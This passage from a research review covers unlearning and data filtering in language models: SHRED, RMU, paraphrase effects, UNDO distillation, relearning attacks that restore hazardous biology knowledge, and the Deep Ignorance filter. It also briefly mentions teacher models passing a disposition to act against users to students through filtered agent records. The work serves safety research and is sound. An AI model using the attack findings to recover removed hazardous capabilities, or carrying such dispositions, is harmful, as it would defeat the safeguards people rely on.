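Hu and colleagues scored each model by how much its continuation of an inserted biography overlapped with the original, with a score of 1 for a perfect copy. They measured side effects with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

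| 8B Hubble model | Overlap with target biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 50.1% |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 50.0% |
| RMU | 0.850 | 50.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 50.3% |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 51.2% |
| Standard model (never saw them) | 0.119 | 51.5% |

SHRED reduces the overlap on the biographies to the level of a model that never saw them, while RMU leaves most of it in place. The book passages are a weak test of unlearning, because their overlap was only 0.197 beforehand, compared with 0.169 in the standard model.

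This is progress on removal, but it doesn't show that SHRED solves the problem Wei and colleagues posed. MMLU doesn't test whether the model still knows the Keep biographies, and Hu and colleagues report no score for them. Their results on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, give some reason for concern, because the average probability of the right answer about authors the model should still know fell from 0.99 to 0.74. They also left SatImp out of the comparison, and three of them worked on Hubble, so an independent test would be useful.

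Their only relearning attack was also on TOFU, where the models had learned the facts through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each unlearned model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten question-and-answer pairs. The probability of the correct answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED and 0.67 for RMU, against 0.05 for a model that had never learned the facts. SHRED therefore left some of the knowledge in the model, though far less than RMU did. It is still unknown how far retraining would restore a biography that appeared 256 times in a Hubble model's pretraining data.

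### Does deduplication make later removal easier?

Every target in the Hubble unlearning test had 256 copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues fixed the number so that differences in memorization wouldn't distort the comparison between methods, but as a result the test can't show whether a text with 16 copies is easier to remove.

No published study seems to have unlearned the same facts from two language models, one trained on deduplicated text and one not. *Data Duplication* (2025) describes the effect of duplicates on unlearning as unexplored and begins to investigate it, but mainly treats duplicates as a way to attack the unlearning process. The claim that deduplication makes later removal easier is therefore an inference. Hubble establishes well that fewer copies lead to weaker memorization, and weaker memorization should leave less to remove. Krishnan and colleagues found that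 frequent facts survive unlearning better than rare ones, which supports the second step, but the mixed results for duplicated secrets are a reason not to treat it as settled. Researchers could test it directly on the Hubble models by separately unlearning the biographies that appear 16, 64 and 256 times and comparing the damage to the other biographies.

Even if the inference holds, deduplication will help more with some targets than with others. A password that appears on 200 copies of one page is an ideal case, because deduplication could reduce it to a single copy, which in Hubble left hardly any trace. It would help much less with a fact that many pages state in different words, and Wei and colleagues could still extract personal details from models trained on reworded biographies. It would help even less with knowledge of a subject like virology, which comes from thousands of different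 papers and textbooks, because a corpus with one copy of each would still teach it.

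## Paraphrases and synthetic text: does variety of wording help or hinder removal?

A deduplicated corpus can still contain one fact in hundreds of different wordings, especially if it includes synthetic paraphrases. This variety might make the fact harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues' results seem to support that, but the people in their data with more varied biographies also had more biographies, so the number could explain the results instead of the variety.

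Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri varied the wording directly in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* and came to the opposite conclusion. Facts that models had learned from several paraphrases were somewhat easier to unlearn. They also found that when a model had learned a fact from a passage full of other facts, unlearning could hardly remove that fact alone. This effect was larger than that of paraphrasing and probably matters more for web text.

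### One fact in three encodings

Wu and colleagues' main dataset, Eval-DU+, contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B on it. They also fine-tuned Llama2-7B on TOFU+, an expanded version of the TOFU benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors.

One fact in Eval-DU+ is that Richard Perry is the father of Reid Perry. Each model learned such facts in one of three encodings:

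| Encoding | What the model reads about Reid's father |
|---|---|
| One wording | "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." |
| Paraphrases | Three sentences, such as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry." |
| Passages | Three versions of a paragraph about Richard Perry, which gives his birth year, birthplace, job and wife, and lists Reid among his four children |

Wu and colleagues then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts from the Eval-DU+ models, or all 40 facts about two authors from the TOFU+ models. One method was plain gradient ascent, without a retain loss. The other used task vectors:

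1. Copy the fine-tuned model and train the copy on the target facts until it overfits them.
2. Subtract the original weights $\theta$ from the copy's weights $\theta_{\text{over}}$. The difference is the task vector, the direction in which the weights move as the model learns the target facts more firmly.
3. Move the original weights the opposite way, with $\alpha$ setting how far:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{over}} - \theta).$$

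Each of the two unlearning methods ran on three kinds of removal text, making six set-ups per model: the exact training text, one new wording of each target fact, and three new wordings of each fact.

To score a fact in Eval-DU+, the researchers gave the model a sentence up to its last keyword and recorded the probability of that keyword. Some sentences test knowledge better than others. The model needs to know the name to finish "The father of Reid Perry is", but it might guess "father" to finish "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his" without knowing the family. The main results use wordings that the model did not see during training or unlearning.

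Stronger unlearning lowers the scores for both target and retained facts, so Wu and colleagues ran each set-up at many strengths and plotted one score against the other. The horizontal axis shows the fraction of the starting target score that is left, and the vertical axis shows the same for the retained score. The normalised score is the area under this curve. If both kinds of knowledge disappear at the same rate, the curve is a diagonal line and the area is 0.5. If the target knowledge disappears before any retained knowledge is lost, the area is 1. A hypothetical curve with 80% of the retained knowledge left when 40% of the target is left, and straight lines on either side of that point, has an area of 0.70.

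### A small gain from paraphrases

Paraphrases helped the models learn. On unseen wordings, Llama2-7B gave the correct keyword an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on one wording. The other two models improved by similar amounts.

Wu and colleagues report that paraphrased training also matched or improved unlearning in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of these used the normalised score, and the other half used a version that doesn't divide by the starting values. The second version favours whichever model knew more to begin with. Suppose target and retained facts both start at a score of $s$, and let $N$ be the normalised area. Extending the curve in a straight line up to the point (1, 1), as Wu and colleagues did, gives an area of about

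$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + s^2\left(N - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

In one set-up on Llama2-7B, the normalised score was 0.62 whether the model was trained on one wording or on paraphrases. The formula predicts unnormalised scores of 0.53 for one wording and 0.56 for paraphrases, and the reported scores are 0.53 and 0.57. The unnormalised score is higher for paraphrases only because the model had learned the facts better.

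The normalised score is therefore the better evidence. Paraphrased training wins or ties on this score in about four out of five comparisons. The gain is fairly consistent but small, with the average over all 24 comparisons rising from 0.605 to 0.635.

The gain from paraphrasing may not come from variety of wording. The models seem to have trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) with one wording as with three, so a paraphrased fact appeared three times as often. Nobody trained a control model on three copies of the same sentence to separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. Wu and colleagues also paraphrased every fact in the dataset, including the ones they wanted to keep, so some of the gain could come from retained facts becoming harder to remove rather than target facts becoming easier to remove.

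This may explain the conflict with Krishnan and colleagues, who compared common and rare facts within one model and found that more of the common ones survived. A fact with many wordings can be hard to erase, yet a model trained entirely on paraphrases can still show a better balance between forgetting and keeping. The normalised score also does not show how much is left. If unlearning halved the scores of both Llama2-7B models, the one trained on paraphrases would still give unseen wordings a probability of 0.34, against about 0.24 for the other. Wu and colleagues ran no relearning attacks, so it is unknown which model would recover its facts sooner.

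In one exception, a single wording was easier to remove, as intuition suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the test using the training sentences themselves instead of new wordings. When gradient ascent on TOFU+ also used those sentences, the model trained on one wording scored 0.90 and the model trained on paraphrases scored 0.78. A string is easier to remove when the model was trained on only that wording and the test checks only for it.

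The wording of the removal text mattered at least as much. For task vectors on the Eval-DU+ models that learned from separate sentences, going from one new wording to three raised the average normalised score from 0.62 to 0.68, but the same change hardly affected gradient ascent. Developers can vary this text without retraining, but *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) notes that unlearning methods often train on only one format, even though a model can express a fact in many. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) connects this weakness to the way harmless fine-tuning can bring back forgotten content. It attributes much of this recovery to shared sentence structure and proposes rewording the target text before unlearning.

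### Facts that share a passage are hard to separate

The passages had a much larger effect. The table gives the average normalised scores for the three models trained on Eval-DU+.

| How the model learned the facts | Facts to remove | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 100 at random | 0.61 |
| Paraphrases | 100 at random | 0.64 |
| Passages | 100 at random | 0.52 |
| Passages | All 102 facts about 12 people | 0.57 |
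| Passages made of separate sentences | 100 at random | 0.61 |

A score of 0.52 means that unlearning destroyed retained facts almost as fast as target facts. With gradient ascent on new wordings, most scores were below 0.5, so the retained facts were destroyed faster. Poor learning can't explain this, because the models trained on passages began with about the same knowledge as those trained on one wording. Each passage came in three versions, so variety of wording didn't prevent it either.

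The Perry family shows why this might happen. If the removal text is the original paragraph, gradient ascent makes every token in it less probable, including Richard's job and his wife's name. A new sentence about Reid's father avoids that problem in theory, but the model learned about Reid from a list of Richard's children, and the weights that produce his name probably help produce the other children's names.

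Two follow-up experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers chose 12 people and removed everything about them, so that each passage contained only target facts or only retained facts. Scores improved in all 18 set-ups. In the second, they returned to random targets but gave each fact its own sentence within the passage. They tested only new wordings as removal text, and the average score for those set-ups rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

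TOFU+ also fits the pattern. Its targets were whole authors, so no passage mixed target and retained facts, and the scores were between 0.58 and 0.60.

Wu and colleagues advise developers to rewrite training text so that information likely to be targeted for removal is in its own sentences or passages. They argue that developers can't always just delete this information before training, because removal requests often arrive after release. For example, one celebrity may want a model to forget the family details in a Wikipedia article, while another is happy for them to stay. This is a good argument for personal data, because a developer can guess what type of fact will have to be removed but not whose. It is weaker for a hazardous subject, which the developer can identify and filter out in advance.

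The experiment may also exaggerate the difficulty, because it used gradient ascent without a retain loss. Training the model to keep Richard's job while it forgets his son might separate the two facts. This may not work, though, because using neighbouring biographies as retain data didn't make unlearning precise in Hubble.

### Does this carry over to pretraining?

The models in these experiments learned every fact through fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain models on controlled text, and they leave pretraining to future work. They note that the Eval-DU+ models learned through the same next-token objective as pretraining, but treat this as only indirect evidence.

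In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues compared unlearning of subjects learned in pretraining with unlearning of subjects learned through fine-tuning. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones. Their two image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, had learned the real subjects in pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. The researchers then unlearned each set with identical settings, using a variant of gradient ascent that weakens as the loss on target examples rises. Performance on the fine-tuned subjects dropped sharply within the first epoch, but performance on the pretrained subjects declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged eight unlearning methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others wrecked the model.

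They also offer a theoretical explanation. A developer can remove fine-tuned facts at no cost to the original model's knowledge by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. For pretrained facts, there is no such set of weights to restore. Let $\gamma$ be the required drop in the target score, and let $K$ be the most that score can change per unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move a distance $d$ of at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose that moving them costs the retained knowledge at least $\mu d^2/2$, less a possible gain of at most $\varepsilon_0 d$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is below $\mu\gamma/(2K)$, the loss of retained knowledge is at least

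$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

The argument depends on the term $\mu d^2/2$, which is based on the assumption that every movement of the weights harms retained knowledge. This amounts to assuming the entanglement that would make pretrained facts hard to remove. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption and present the bound as conditional.

Famous faces probably appear very often in pretraining data, so frequency could also account for some of the difference. *PULSE* (2025), an earlier benchmark that separates fine-tuned from pretrained knowledge, has the same problem because it deliberately selects celebrities the model already knows well. Chew and colleagues also fine-tuned and unlearned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

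Even so, Wu and colleagues' results probably come from the easier case. The finding about passages seems more likely to carry over, because ordinary articles mix facts in this way. An average gain of 0.03 from paraphrasing could easily disappear or change sign in a model that learned the facts over a long pretraining run.

### Hubble's paraphrase models

The Hubble suite includes two models pretrained on paraphrases, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues trained them on 100 billion tokens with the same insertions as in their main models, except that GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the invented biographies and the questions from the MMLU benchmark. A biography assigned 256 copies appeared in 256 versions, and an automatic check ensured that each version still contained every personal detail. The wording therefore varied while the number of appearances stayed the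 same, a control that the fine-tuning experiment lacked.

The effect of paraphrasing on memorization depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8B model a biography with one detail missing and asked it to choose the right one, the model trained on exact copies was correct 100% of the time and the model trained on paraphrases 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model was more accurate if the biography had appeared many times. Wei and colleagues conclude that paraphrases build a stronger memory for meaning, while exact copies build a memory for the text.

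This was not true of every model or kind of text. The 1B paraphrase model couldn't write out personal details itself. Paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help either model answer the original questions, on which both scored no better than chance.

The name-only result is more worrying for privacy, because someone looking for a person's details is more likely to have a name than a nearly complete copy of the training text. Rewording documents may prevent a model from reciting them, but it can also make the facts in them easier to find.

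Wei and colleagues did not try to unlearn anything from the paraphrase models, but they also released an 8B model trained on exact copies and 100 billion tokens. Researchers could unlearn the same biographies from this model and the 8B paraphrase model, then compare how much training each needs to relearn them. This would be the cleanest available test of whether varied wording helps or hinders removal, and it wouldn't require any new pretraining.

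### Training on false biology

Synthetic text could also serve as a safeguard. Filtering can leave a model without knowledge of a subject, and training it on synthetic text that contains false information about that subject might make it give wrong answers confidently. An attacker would then have to correct those errors as well as teach it the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their filtered models after researchers at Anthropic reported success with a similar idea.

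O'Brien and colleagues started with a collection of papers related to WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two false versions of it. The weak version was meant to contain errors that a non-expert would miss. In the strong version, Claude changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data.

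The false documents slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions. They brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone on the other tests, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on biology. In a smaller experiment, Claude rewrote answers to harmful requests to be willing but incompetent. Training two 1.7-billion-parameter models on these answers didn't protect the models against attacks.

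O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents, though false, made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing. Guessing works well on WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the full test. However, the researchers had already removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so the model could not compare the choices, though familiarity with the vocabulary might still help.

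Their other explanation is that Claude corrupted each document separately. One document might give a false account of a virus while another gave a different one, so the training data contained no consistent alternative to the truth. The weak version may also have left true statements in place between the errors, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't test for this. The result is evidence only against this way of making false documents. A consistent set of false claims would be much harder to write for a whole field than for a few facts.

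### What share of the text is synthetic?

No published study seems to have varied the share of model-written text in a pretraining corpus and then measured how well unlearning worked or how quickly the model relearned. In the nearest experiments, Wu and colleagues used invented text throughout and varied its form, while Wei and colleagues changed the wording of insertions that made up less than 0.1% of the corpus. *FictionalQA* (2025) introduces a synthetic dataset for studying how models acquire facts and recommends it for research on unlearning, but includes no unlearning experiments.

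To separate the effect of the share of synthetic text from that of variety, researchers would have to replace human sentences with synthetic ones while keeping the facts, the number of times each appears and the range of wordings the same. They could then apply one unlearning method to all the models and measure how much training each one needs to relearn the facts.

Synthetic text can also bring a filtered subject back into the corpus. A developer might remove virology from web data and then add textbooks written by a model that trained on unfiltered data, some of which might cover virology. Filtering the textbooks too could catch most of this material. Paraphrasing might also help a document get past a keyword filter by replacing technical terms with ordinary ones. Both risks are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much a model learns about a filtered subject in either way.

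A student model can pick up a teacher model's behaviour even from text that looks harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a student picked up its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, provided both started from the same base model. Later studies also found transfer between different model families. In the paper's own experiments, the researchers removed the harmful actions from some records of an AI agent performing a task, then trained models on what was left. They concluded that this filtering did not make the data safe, because the teacher's disposition was spread throughout the records.

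That evidence is about dispositions, and knowledge may behave differently. A tendency to act against a user's interests can affect thousands of small choices in a text, and a student might pick it up from their general pattern. A laboratory procedure consists of many specific details, such as temperatures, quantities and the order of steps, and a student could learn it from text about gardening only if that text somehow encoded each detail. Hidden transfer of a whole technical subject therefore seems much less likely than a teacher writing about it in a document that the filter misses. Knowledge can also fail to pass from teacher to student, which is why some researchers train a new student on the outputs of an unlearned model.

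## Two models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds: the distillation experiments

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues asked how secure a model would be if, judging by its answers, unlearning had succeeded completely. Unlearning methods generally aim to make a model respond like an oracle, a model that never saw the target domain. Lee and colleagues used models small enough that they could train an oracle. They then trained an ordinary model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost the same predictions, and measured how quickly each learned the target domain.

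### Imitating a model that knows no Korean

In the main experiment, the goal was to remove Korean and keep English. The reference model had 100 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion tokens, half in each language. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on English, with about 1 billion tokens.

The imitation used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The oracle was the teacher for two students, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both trained on the same mixture of English and Korean text, and both ended up with predictions nearly identical to the oracle's.

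Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens) and tracked their loss on held-out Korean text. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates and took the attacker's best result at each checkpoint. The student that began as the reference model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, even though it had matched the oracle's predictions before the attack. The student that began with random weights learned at about the oracle's speed.

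The result was the same for arithmetic, where addition and subtraction were the skills to keep and multiplication and division were the skills to remove. These models had 300 million parameters and were pretrained on about 100 million tokens. The attack again lasted 500 steps, or about 2 million tokens, with the same search over learning rates. Performance was measured by accuracy on held-out problems.

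### What the comparison isolates

An unlearned model and a filtered model usually differ in both their current behaviour and the text they learned from. If the unlearned model relearns faster, its current behaviour could be the reason. For example, it may still rank the right answer second and need only a little training to rank it first. Training the unlearned model to imitate the oracle removes that explanation. The two models then have the same design, give nearly the same predictions and face the same attack, so the difference in speed has to come from what earlier training left in their weights.

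The student with random weights shows that distillation itself does not make a model easy to attack. It was distilled on as much Korean text as the other student, but it was trained to match the predictions of a teacher that had no Korean ability.

The distillation experiments leave one gap. The student that began as the reference model had also had more training overall, and experience with any second language might speed up the learning of Korean. *Lost but not erased* (2026) tests this idea in speech models. Some models were trained on German and then switched abruptly to French, which made them lose their German. They relearned German in fewer steps than it took models trained first on English and then on French to learn it. The advantage therefore came from the early German training, not from early training on just any second language.

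That experiment is also some evidence that the Hubble models that saw inserted text only early in training would relearn it quickly. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives another reason to suspect this. Most of its pairs of networks with different early training came to behave alike once they trained on the same data, but their internal representations still differed after 50,000 further updates.

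For unlearning, this means that a better forget loss may not be enough if it depends only on the model's outputs, because even a model with a perfect score would still relearn the capability too fast.

### Training a fresh or damaged copy

The results from the student with random weights also suggest a remedy. A developer who has no oracle can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on target text. MaxEnt raised the reference model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model's outputs contained almost no information about Korean for a student to copy.

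With all three methods, the student relearned the target domain more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. A student can learn whatever target ability its teacher still shows, and the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the target problems, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt. It also solved only 62% of the retained problems, compared with 80% for MaxEnt.

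Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To reduce this, the researchers developed UNDO, which starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the pretrained model. Call the resulting weights $\theta_{\text{s}}$.
2. Copy these weights, shrink them and add random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{s}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

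3. Train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs on unlabelled text. Stop when it recovers 95% of the unlearned model's performance on retained knowledge, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

$\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, every weight keeps 40% of its value before the noise is added. If both are 1, the copy is a new random network. In practice $\alpha$ mattered far more than $\beta$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

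More damage made the models more robust but slower to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably on Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained with perfect filtering, using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### Is it worth the price?

Some critics found this trade-off disappointing, because getting halfway from ordinary unlearning to the robustness of filtering took about 30% of the compute for full retraining. The researchers replied that no such intermediate option had existed before, and that their attack was very strong. Even the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division, reached about 50% on those problems by the end of the attack.

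The oracle's score is less surprising because the multiplication problems used only whole numbers from 1 to 20. Apart from differences in wording, there were just 400 problems to learn, and an attacker with 2 million tokens can teach a model much of this multiplication from scratch. The reply therefore explains why accuracy looks high after the attack, but it doesn't answer the complaint about compute, because the robustness scale already uses the filtered model as its upper end.

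The 60 to 80% figure also leaves out the original pretraining. A developer who knows in advance which subject to exclude would need one filtered run, whereas UNDO would take a full run followed by most of another. UNDO makes more sense when developers discover the problem after pretraining. It also suits those who already distil large models into smaller ones to save on running costs, since unlearning the teacher first adds little compute.

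The saving on labels is also disputed. Critics pointed out that a developer can label a small sample, train a classifier on it and run the classifier over the whole corpus. The researchers answered that unlearning is easier to correct, because a developer can adjust it until the teacher behaves as intended before distilling it, while the effect of a filter becomes clear only after a pretraining run.

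### Results on WMDP

The case for UNDO is weaker on a model that people might use. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and measured recovery on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They ran seven kinds of attack and varied the learning rate in each. UNDO slowed relearning more than MaxEnt or RMU alone did in every case. But it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

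The researchers blame this on too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining corpus, whereas the small models had needed 20 to 35% of theirs at an $\alpha$ of 0.6. The effect of stronger damage on Gemma fits that explanation:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used for the WMDP tests) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
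| 0.6 | 25%, the level of guessing |

If Gemma needed 35% of its corpus, that would be 700 billion tokens. A large company could afford this, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work. Korean is also much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from the rest of biology.

*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (November 2026) presents a method that needs less compute. It shrinks the model's weights and partly repairs them to estimate an oracle's predictions, then trains the original model towards those predictions. The Korean experiment is a reason for caution, because a model that starts from its old weights can agree closely with an oracle and still relearn quickly.

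Distillation may also transmit more than the teacher's visible behaviour. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained on a numerical prediction task continued unrelated lists of words, and a student trained on the teacher's output probabilities for those lists. The student partly learned the prediction task, with an average error of 3.73 against the teacher's 1.05. A student that trained only on the words the teacher chose did no better than always guessing the average. UNDO also trains on the teacher's full output probabilities, so an unlearned teacher could in principle leak knowledge this way.

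The teacher in that experiment had not gone through unlearning, and its student was already a trained model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that hidden preferences can transfer even when the teacher and student don't share initial weights or pretraining data, so using an untrained student may not prevent leakage. The best evidence against serious leakage is still that distilled students relearn slowly, which researchers have shown only for small models and simple domains.

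### How harmless text undoes ordinary unlearning

Ordinary unlearning often fails against attacks much weaker than those above, which helps justify distillation. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. For WMDP, they used general information from public articles. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

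Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 5.92 before unlearning and 1.27 after gradient ascent. Fine-tuning on the general text brought it back to 6.2. Four other unlearning methods lowered the score to between 1.06 and 2.19, and fine-tuning raised it to between 4.97 and 6.14. Hu and colleagues used fixed learning rates and did not search for the one that best reversed the unlearning, so a tuned attack might recover more.

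The researchers checked on TOFU that the fine-tuning text wasn't simply teaching the answers. After fine-tuning on this text, a model that had learned nothing else about TOFU's authors produced none of the missing book titles, while an unlearned model produced up to 40%. With RMU, multiple-choice accuracy returned easily, but the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences about the unlearned subject again.

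A smaller test connects recovery to repetition in the training data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred one, three, five or seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it for 17 steps on text that contained "Anthony" but not "Mark", and tested whether "Mark" came back:

| Times the pair occurred | Pair recovered |
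|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 7 | 100% |

Krishnan and colleagues' work on common and rare facts did not include this kind of relearning test, but the result here is consistent with theirs. Repetition made the pair easier to bring back even after unlearning had hidden it completely. However, this is a toy example with one pair of names that the model learned through fine-tuning.

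### Shared topic or shared sentence structure?

Hu and colleagues attribute recovery to how closely the new text is related to the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* puts more weight on sentence structure. It re-examines BLUR, a benchmark released after Hu and colleagues' work, which ranked fine-tuning texts by how close their topics were to the forgotten text and found more recovery from closer ones. The closer texts were also longer, so a single pass through them took more training steps. When the researchers used the same number of steps for every text and took the best result from any point in training, most of the closer texts' advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as text about the characters.

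The main experiment used TOFU and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Unlearning targeted questions about authors' full names. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, including their names. Another contained similarly worded questions about different authors' full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set recovered none of the unlearned names, while fine-tuning on the second recovered them quickly. The learning rate was fixed. Neither set recovered the names in a model retrained without the target authors, so the knowledge must have been in the unlearned model's weights.

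The likely reason is that many of the target answers began with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is". Gradient ascent suppressed these phrases more than the names that followed. Training on harmless examples with the same phrases then made the model able to produce the names again. Rewording the questions before unlearning caused gradient ascent to suppress the names more, and after 50 unlearning steps, training on the harmless examples no longer brought them back.

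TOFU's rigid questions probably exaggerate the effect, and hazardous knowledge from pretraining comes in far more varied forms. But Lee and colleagues had a related problem with WMDP. They struggled to unlearn biology using the benchmark's own texts, and suspected that the models were telling the target and retained texts apart by superficial differences. They rewrote both as questions and answers to remove those differences.

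### Newer methods that resist relearning

Recent measurements suggest that ordinary unlearning is still fragile. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 26% after unlearning, which is close to chance. It rose to 51% after three passes of fine-tuning on target text, and to 63% in a relearning test with 60 samples. With loss terms added to hinder relearning, accuracy in the 60-sample test was 36%.

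*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the fragility. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the paper's theorems imply that fine-tuning can most easily undo changes in these dominant directions. Its method removes the dominant directions before computing the forget loss, which forces unlearning to change the minor directions instead.

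*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with its method did not resurface under harmless fine-tuning, a milder test than an attack with target text. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery under both harmless fine-tuning and fine-tuning on target text in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The protected model also became better at learning an unrelated task, sorting news articles, so general resistance to training can't explain the reduced recovery.

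## A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained without hazardous biology: Deep Ignorance

The best results from distillation came from models with at most a few hundred million parameters and from subjects like Korean and multiplication. *Deep Ignorance* tests data filtering on larger models and on a subject that developers worry about. O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological weapons. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

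### A keyword list and a classifier

The pretraining corpus contained about 410 million documents, far too many for a large language model to read cheaply. The full filter therefore has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each one contains target knowledge. Documents above a threshold leave the training data.

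About 92% of the pretraining documents and 91% of the annealing documents passed the first stage, so fewer than one in ten went to the classifier.

To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in the target domain. The same model then judged whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in target papers. This left 6,178 terms, some of them very broad. A random sample includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies".

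The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents that included target papers, general biology papers and web pages. Because hazardous information might also appear outside scientific journals, another Llama model rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier rejects a document if any part of it has a probability of being hazardous above 1.05%. At that threshold it removed about 5% of the annealing documents, compared with 2% at a threshold of 50%.

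The two main versions, called the strong filter and the weak filter, differ only in their annealing data. In pretraining, both use the blocklist alone and drop every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The strong filter uses the same method in annealing, where it removed 9.36%. The weak filter adds the classifier in annealing and removed 4.96%. It then replaces the removed documents with ones that the blocklist flagged but the classifier did not, which keeps the share of scientific text about the same.

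### How accurate was the filter?

The blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision on a test set of papers and web pages. Shilov and colleagues mistakenly attribute these figures to the classifier, for which O'Brien and colleagues report no precision or recall.

The blocklist's recall on ordinary web text is also uncertain. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test set, so the test could not reveal any pages it missed. The 98% depends on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. A forum post that explains the same material in everyday words might get through. The precision figure is also hard to apply to web text, because about a third of the test documents concerned the target, a much higher share than in web text. The researchers did not measure accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work.

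The researchers looked at random samples of what the filters removed. Most of the documents removed from the annealing data were scientific papers, many on medicine, public health or virology. But the weak filter also removed a news article about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short. The low threshold probably contributed to such mistakes, and the labelling instructions for the classifier's training data may have too, since they told Llama to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID.

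Filtering took little computation despite the size of the corpus. Running both stages on all the data used 0.83% as much computation as a training run, and the weak filter used 0.61%. About two-thirds of the larger figure came from using Llama to prepare training data for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model.

### Matching the training runs

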